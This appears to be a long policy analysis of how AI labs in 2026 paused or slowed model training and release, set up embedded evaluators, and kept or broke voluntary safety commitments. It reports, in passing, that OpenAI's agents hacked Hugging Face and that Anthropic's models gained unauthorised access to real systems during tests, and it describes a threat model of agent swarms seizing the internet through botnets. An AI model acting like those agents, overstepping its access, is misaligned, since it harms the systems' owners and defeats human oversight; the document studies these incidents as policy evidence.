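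Anthropic gave up some revenue, though it hasn't said how much. It set the price for partners at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model produced. But it also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so some use brought in no new money. Anthropic may have had little spare computing capacity for a general release anyway. When it released a similar model in June, it planned to remove that model from subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity to keep it there.

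The restriction did not slow Anthropic's research in any obvious way. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, the day the new safety policy took effect. Anthropic did not lose its technical position either. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, at less than half the price. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 led the field on nearly all the benchmarks the company had tested.

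Fable 5 did have a continuing commercial disadvantage. To prevent misuse, Anthropic diverted requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. It estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but admitted that the safeguards would block some harmless work and frustrate some users.

There is little sign that outside pressure influenced the April decision. Anthropic might have expected blame, lawsuits or government intervention if criminals had used Mythos, but nobody is known to have demanded that it hold the model back. The case is therefore better evidence of what a lab can give up under competition than of what campaigners can win. Anthropic later suspended Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July to comply with US export controls (Willison, 2026). That suspension wasn't a concession, because the law required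 it.

### The training pauses of summer 2026

A lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. Pausing training could hurt the lab more, because it can slow every later model as well. OpenAI confirmed on 18 August 2026 that it had paused training after its agents hacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI gave no date for the largest run, and seems to have postponed it rather than stopped it halfway, since it called the run "planned".

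OpenAI attributed the delay of its Astra model to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over such concerns. A voluntary framework therefore seems to have had some influence on a decision that cost money.

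OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a total cost. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, and this use will continue for as long as the monitoring does. A significant number of Astra research tasks also remained paused.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after Axios reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on the model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release might have come earlier without the pause, but OpenAI was plainly still competitive. The disadvantage of postponing the larger run would show only in later models.

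Anthropic also paused some training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Most of the training had resumed by publication on 31 August. In the spring, before those incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.

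Some people in the industry credited the employees' statement with the summer pauses. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked on X whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The timing makes this doubtful for OpenAI. The company stopped some research work immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and by 30 July, soon after the statement came out, Axios had reported Altman's remark that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The statement also didn't ask individual labs to pause. It may have made the companies more willing to announce or extend their pauses, but the accidents were the main reason for them.

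The two companies slowed at about the same time, which limited how far either could fall behind. Neither seems to have made its pause conditional on the other's, since Anthropic disclosed its training pause only after OpenAI's had ended. Nolan observed that they appeared to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. If so, competition encourages a lab to show some restraint but discourages it from going much further.

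Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers put safety ahead of speed, and pacing across the field, which requires coordination between companies and government. The distinction helps explain why the labs could pause in August and still say that they couldn't slow down alone. If a lab's own agents keep breaking out of tests, the lab can reduce that danger by fixing its systems, whatever its rivals do. It also has a selfish reason to fix them, because it could be liable for the damage. But if the danger is that AI research will soon run faster than people can oversee it, one lab's pause just leaves the work to others.

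The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown across the industry than against a short pause to repair a lab's own safeguards. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, on the longer-term problem. He wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic also asked for a verifiable mechanism, and wanted it to be lawful, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

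### Spending a lead

Even for longer slowdowns, the two-lab example may exaggerate how helpless a lab is, because it treats the labs as equals. A lab that is six months ahead can pause for three months and still be ahead.

Suppose only one payoff changes. Lab A is well ahead, so it gets 2.5 instead of 0 when it slows alone. Lab B still does better by racing, whatever Lab A does. Lab A knows this, so it slows alone, without an agreement or a penalty, because slowing gets it 2.5 and racing gets it 2.

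A leader's restraint also does more good than a follower's. Until a rival catches up, only the leader can release the most dangerous model, so holding it back keeps it out of the wrong hands. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning in its revised policy, which promises delay when the company has a significant lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company frustrating but agrees that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do admirable things.

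This objection has limits. A lead eventually runs out, and a lab can't know exactly how large its lead is when rivals keep their best models private. The lead also has to be measured against the nearest competitor that won't slow down, which may not be American. According to Axios, US labs and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead, since its openly available models are closing the gap.

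Leaders may also persuade themselves that their lead is too useful to give up. Amodei argues that a company can do more to pull its competitors towards better safety practices when it is ahead. He acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. A lab that reasons this way can always find a safety argument for keeping its lead a little longer.

Anthropic is now testing how much of its lead a lab can give up. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). How much ground it loses will depend on how long the pause lasts and whether a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

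## The 2026 pledges to slow AI development

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival labs publicly agreed the same day. Anthropic began a release pause eleven weeks later, in November. These pledges are the hardest test of the competing views among the labs' concessions, because labs have more reason to protect their speed than anything else. Sceptics would expect the leaders to endorse the idea and carry on as before. People who think pressure works would expect real restraint, since the public and Congress were alarmed. If competition keeps labs from slowing down, they should have offered to slow down together and done much less alone.

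### Nine hours in September

That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. The midterm elections were about seven weeks away, and Berkowitz wrote that legislators had suddenly realised they could win support by cracking down on AI. Some were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so it could act. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

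On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His second reason was the attack by OpenAI's agents. It had done little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every lab to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

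An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X, which surprised people in the industry because he had deliberately stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

None of these endorsements committed a company to do anything. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. On that reading, September resembled July 2023, when companies also made voluntary promises while legislators considered laws. But the 2023 commitments never mentioned slowing down. By September 2026, the companies' leaders had endorsed a position that their own staff, critics and politicians could judge them by.

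Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it as a private company. He gave the interview on the Friday, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he could not have been responding to its publication.

It is hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up. In July it was considering a share sale as early as 2027, so ruling out 2026 may have changed its plans little, and it could still raise money privately. But Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If OpenAI could have raised a similar sum in 2026, it let its closest rival raise money first, and the decision would be one of the labs' most expensive concessions. However, there is no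 public evidence that a 2026 sale was ready.

### What Anthropic offered alone

Amodei set out three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them without waiting for anyone else.

That step was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also wanted governments to require other frontier companies to admit them.

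The second step was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone if these two steps failed.

The unilateral step, admitting evaluators, was therefore the one that didn't directly slow development, since a lab can admit them and still develop models as quickly as before. It could still make a joint slowdown more stable, because evaluators would raise the chance of catching a lab that cheated.

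Altman praised employee-like access. Within days of Amodei's promise, OpenAI also said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan. OpenAI planned to let outside groups test models during training.

This is roughly what Amodei means by a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. In his second essay, published in November, he wrote that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He said that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost without fail become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a concession can help a lab recruit, and its rivals have to copy it to keep up. OpenAI's quick response fits this account,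 although OpenAI was also under pressure from Congress and had to answer for an accident of its own.

Amodei wrote that the conditional part of his plan, a coordinated slowdown, would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". OpenAI had described its own security work that summer as costly, which is consistent with Amodei's claim because a company that slows alongside its rivals may keep its competitive position but still earn less than it otherwise would have.

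A leading lab keeps its advantage under a limit on speed but can lose it under a limit on capability. Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, and both agree to work at half speed. Lab B then needs six months to reach Lab A's current position, so the agreement doubles the lead in calendar time. If the agreement instead stops both labs at the same level of capability until their safeguards improve, Lab A reaches that level first and has to wait while Lab B catches up.

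A lab that is ahead has reason to prefer the first kind, but in November Amodei proposed the second, asking for a law that would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic could lose its lead under such a law. It would lose much less of it if its safety work were also ahead, because it could then meet the requirement sooner than its rivals.

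### Objections to the plan

Late that Saturday, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture is when companies get regulation written to suit themselves.

Berkowitz names Sacks among the technology figures who warned that same day that a slowdown would let foreign adversaries catch up. Under the two arguments together, a lab has no acceptable answer, because slowing down alone helps China and asking everyone to slow down is self-serving. But even if Sacks is inconsistent, daring a lab to act before anyone forces its competitors to do the same is a good way to find out how much its endorsement was worth.

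The accusation of capture is weaker against Amodei's detailed proposals than against the September endorsements. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would let the government block their internal training as well as their releases. Companies that want light regulation usually ask for a federal law that stops states from setting stronger rules, and for protection from liability if they comply with the law. Amodei opposed both, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him.

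The rules could still favour companies that are already large, even if the proposal is sincere. A newcomer that reached the frontier would have to host evaluators, pass mandatory tests and wait before using its best model for research. Anthropic could meet these requirements more easily.

Other critics doubt that companies should judge how dangerous their own work is. In September, Anthropic still planned to choose its evaluators and decide what to do with their advice. Writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Lifland (2026) responded in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* by supporting government power to block training and releases. He expected many contested judgments because the science of risk assessment is immature, but thought this was better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits themselves.

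The government showed little interest in taking on that responsibility. Parekh recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call for pacing, and that the government then called it a hoax. This mattered more for the second and third steps than for the first, because a company that will slow down only with the government's help has offered very little if the government ridicules the idea.

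Amodei did have a legal reason for needing that help. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging", presumably because of competition law. This is a fair reason not to sign a private agreement on pace, but it doesn't apply to admitting evaluators or postponing a training run, which a company can decide to do by itself.

In September, Amodei accepted that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China. He later estimated that American companies' lead was rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

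Sacks and the AI Futures Project both think competition with China is a serious problem for the plan. Sacks treats it as a reason to keep going. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows, so the US probably needs an international agreement. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

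Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. Much of the disagreement depends on how long safety research needs. Amodei's September essay suggests that another year or two might help solve most of the problem. If it would, a slowdown no longer than the American lead is worthwhile even without China's participation, but if researchers need a decade, such a slowdown only postpones the danger.

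### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.

The accord is voluntary, but its provision for outside auditors adapts one part of Anthropic's September promise and applies it to the company's main American competitors. Some people blame competition for the labs' refusals, and the accord is a small example of what they would expect, because companies agreed to outside scrutiny when their rivals did too.

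Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". This lets a company choose auditors, who are less intrusive and may only visit, check documents against a standard and leave. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators who could watch a model being developed and talk to the staff building it.

The deadlines announced on 3 December may require the companies to choose auditors a month before they know what standards those auditors will apply, because the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until the end of January. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by 31 December. Labs that already had such teams can easily meet that commitment.

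The accord bound all the companies to oversight, but none of its requirements limits how fast they may develop AI. It therefore provides little evidence about whether labs would slow down if their rivals had to.

International coordination advanced even less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", wording similar to that of the Seoul commitments. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

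A global agreement on the pace of AI development needs the US and China above all, and neither has signed the Paris Call. Google's absence is also notable because Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction two months earlier. Companies may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to safety, but the agreement required so little of its signatories that it could hardly have changed how quickly anyone worked.

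### Who decides what the evaluators publish

Anthropic acted quickly on its own promise, announcing on 18 September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models and test their safeguards from inside Anthropic. According to the announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

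Critics had reason to ask how independent Accenture could be as an evaluator, because it also helps businesses adopt AI and so has a commercial interest in the industry's growth. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation, what information evaluators should see or how they should report it.

As of 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to the Reuters report that Stan relays. Ideas discussed for protecting trade secrets included having lab staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

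Both ideas would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. Employees may speak less freely if someone from management is listening, and an evaluator who has seen only one lab can't compare its practices with another's. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, though it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some labs, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

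By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

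Two METR publications show what that authority means in practice. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and came from an earlier arrangement. It assessed Anthropic's claims about misalignment and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

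The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and was based on much deeper access. It says that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that this time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

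The contrast makes sense because the October reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, and so had little confidential information to disclose, while the November team saw internal data. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence but also shows them more that the company wants to keep confidential, so the public may learn METR's opinion without being able to check it.

Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is also plausible. Publishing the details of how it speeds up research could help rivals speed up theirs, which is the opposite of what an evaluator wants. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell whether the motive was safety or commercial interest.

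METR had started the November assessment on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so the September promise extended an existing relationship. But the promise also made Anthropic's access arrangements a public matter, and a rival can now ask for comparable terms or explain why it won't offer them.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei asked Congress for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and pacing of frontier AI development. He also listed the steps Anthropic was taking without such a law. Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

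| Measure | Terms | What it may cost Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research to make later models more capable; safety and security work can use it | Slower research |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January at the earliest | A later model |
| Release pause | No general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests | Revenue from postponed launches |
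| Staff | Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and safeguards; more than 100 others are following | Fewer people improving capabilities |
| Security | Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models; over 18,000 security issues fixed | Staff time, partly repaid by better protection of secrets |

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that some launches had already slipped and that the staff now moving include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. Sceptics say labs won't make sacrifices of this kind. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, unlike the summer's pauses.

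The pretraining delay received most of the attention. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could halve Anthropic's lead.

Lifland thought the waiting period mattered more. Normally a lab can put a new model to work on its successor at once, and the successor can then help with the model after that. A wait inserts a gap each time. His group's modelling compared how far each measure would push back two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

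| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The group assumed that the wait would stay in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research and, for the longer wait, that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's version covers only models that "advance the frontier", and Anthropic will presumably judge which ones do. A series of small improvements might escape the rule.

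By contrast, in the group's model the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considered a slight underestimate. Anthropic has postponed one training run without stopping research, so its staff can keep finding better methods. A product can therefore be delayed by six weeks while the technology is delayed by only a few days. The product delay is the better measure of what Anthropic conceded, because customers and investors respond to products, but the public's gain depends more on the delay to the technology.

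Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). On the day of the announcement, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Shareholders may have thought that the company could withstand the delay, or that the delay made harsher regulation less likely. Nolan mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may also have contributed to the rise.

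If the market did welcome the delay, that weakens the claim that investors punish caution. It also makes the concession look less damaging, at least to the lab's access to capital. The lab could still lose a lot of revenue or fall far behind in capability if a competitor uses the time well.

Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every frontier company, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, about a sixth to a quarter as long. A Reuters report in The Straits Times connected the difference to investor pressure and the need to keep pace with competitors. The 14-day period is longer than a strict sceptic would predict, but much shorter than Anthropic's own description of the danger seems to call for. It best fits the view that competition limits unilateral concessions without ruling them out.

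Amodei answered that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation, and that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. Lifland also saw some value in a lab practising the technique. A trial can show where the rule is hard to define before legislators have to draft it.

Outside pressure probably played some part, though it is hard to say how much. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke there. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were building.

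The November measures meet a small part of the protesters' demands. It is unclear how far the protest caused them, because Anthropic must have decided against starting pretraining in November either before the crowd assembled or soon after. Amodei had also been arguing for slower development since September. A company whose chief executive already agrees with part of a demand may need less pressure to meet that part, but may be no easier to persuade on the rest.

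Mowshowitz was unconvinced by the strategy behind the measures. He argued that by staying ahead, Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He did not think the first race made up for the second, because he considered even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". He also pointed out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

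Anthropic has postponed a model and accepted a wait, but it still intends to stay among the leading labs. A lab could test how much influence it would have from second place by waiting 60 days instead of 14.

### Whether anything slowed

METR's November assessment is the best evidence on the speed of development inside a frontier lab. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

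The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

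When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent acceleration look larger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. But much of the evidence involved tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already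 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Amodei was therefore right in September that development had sped up. METR's assessment can't show whether his promises slowed it again. It compared the year after October 2025 with the period before, and METR's team left on 29 October, less than seven weeks after the first essay and a month before Anthropic announced the waiting period. METR did establish how much development had sped up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

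Model releases don't suggest restraint across the industry either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra nine days before Altman endorsed pacing, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Meta, which wasn't one of the four labs in the September exchange, introduced its most capable models in October. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, as Constantin observed. Hassabis had endorsed an essay that named self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

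Releases are a late indicator of a lab's pace, since a model released in November may have finished most of its training before September. A lab could also pace its development by taking more time over safeguards and still release a better model every few months, particularly if AI keeps speeding up its research.

At METR's central estimate, a year of work at Anthropic produces about two years of progress at the old rate, and the new measures would have to offset that acceleration. If the company had stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still have made nearly 1.8 years' worth in the year. It actually stopped much less, because its researchers kept working while the training run waited.

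## Were the promises kept?

Sceptics expect a lab to keep a promise only until doing so becomes expensive, while people who think pressure works expect the promise to last as long as someone can penalise the lab for breaking it. Most of the labs' promises carried no penalty, so both groups would expect labs to break the expensive ones. They differ over the cheap ones, which sceptics would expect labs to keep even when nobody is checking.

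### Scoring the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani made the fullest check of the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, using public evidence up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

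OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 53%, varying by about a point between versions of the paper. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Every company reported what its models could do, which it had a reason to advertise anyway. None got credit for helping citizens understand AI.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 23% in one place, but that is impossible with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds.) Labs have their own reasons to guard their weights, so the low scores are probably a result of the paper's method rather than broken promises.

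Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a company that published nothing scored zero. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not publish how, since the details could help a thief. Some companies that received zeros also mostly don't develop models.

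Later signatories had less time to comply, especially Apple, which signed in July 2024 and had only five months. The difference in time explains less of the gap between the two 2023 groups, because both had at least 15 months.

The scoring method could also overstate how well companies did. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour, because nobody had recorded what each company was already doing when it signed.

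The low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse. Companies averaged 34%, and eight scored zero. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that has one has good reason to publicize it. Companies therefore do seem to have neglected this promise, though it would have cost little to keep. Salesforce cited its scheme as proof that it had kept its promise, but Wang and colleagues found that it hadn't specified whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

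### What other reviewers found

A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported assessments from people who follow the labs. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta's schemes for rewarding people who report flaws excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models.

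Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment. OpenAI may have widened its scheme by then, or the yes-or-no questions may have been too easy to satisfy. OpenAI also earned every point for red-teaming, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, it planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Published documents can show that a company tested a model, but not whether it would have accepted a delay if the results had been bad.

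Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments named that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-replication.

Outsiders who found a flaw in a model could also have trouble reporting it. In February 2024 many signatories, though not Google or Nvidia, had no working contact for such reports. Expense can't explain this, since an email address costs almost nothing.

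In February 2024, 27 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, which contained eight commitments. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, later asked the companies what they had done, and 12 answered, according to its report *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Across that request and two earlier chances to report, companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average. The Center did not verify the companies' claims, so the real record may be worse, or it could be better if some companies acted without reporting it.

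The Center also asked about the White House commitments. Amazon (2025) wrote about protecting its customers' data but didn't mention model weights. Google went through the commitments one by one and, under information sharing, listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, which is weak evidence that it kept the White House ones. FedScoop reported that shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, only a handful of companies would comment publicly on whether they were still following the White House commitments.

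### Who published a safety framework

In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen signatories did so, if xAI's draft counts.

| Result | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework published by the Paris summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Draft by the summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
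| No framework by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

xAI had said it would finish its policy within three months, but took six. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the ten companies, along with Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original signatories. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, graded all sixteen when the deadline arrived. None got better than a B-, and six got an F, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

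Writing a framework takes some staff time but doesn't delay a model's release, so the six signatories without one broke a promise that was easy to keep. Most of them were some way behind the leading labs. They might argue that their models were unlikely to become dangerous enough to need a framework, but that was just as true when they signed.

Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Mistral, which came last in the index, replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. That doesn't explain the missing framework, because Meta published one while also giving models away. Mistral has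 signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which requires a framework for the EU's AI Office, so it may have written one that the public can't see.

### What the frameworks promise, and for how long

The frameworks that companies did publish are mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

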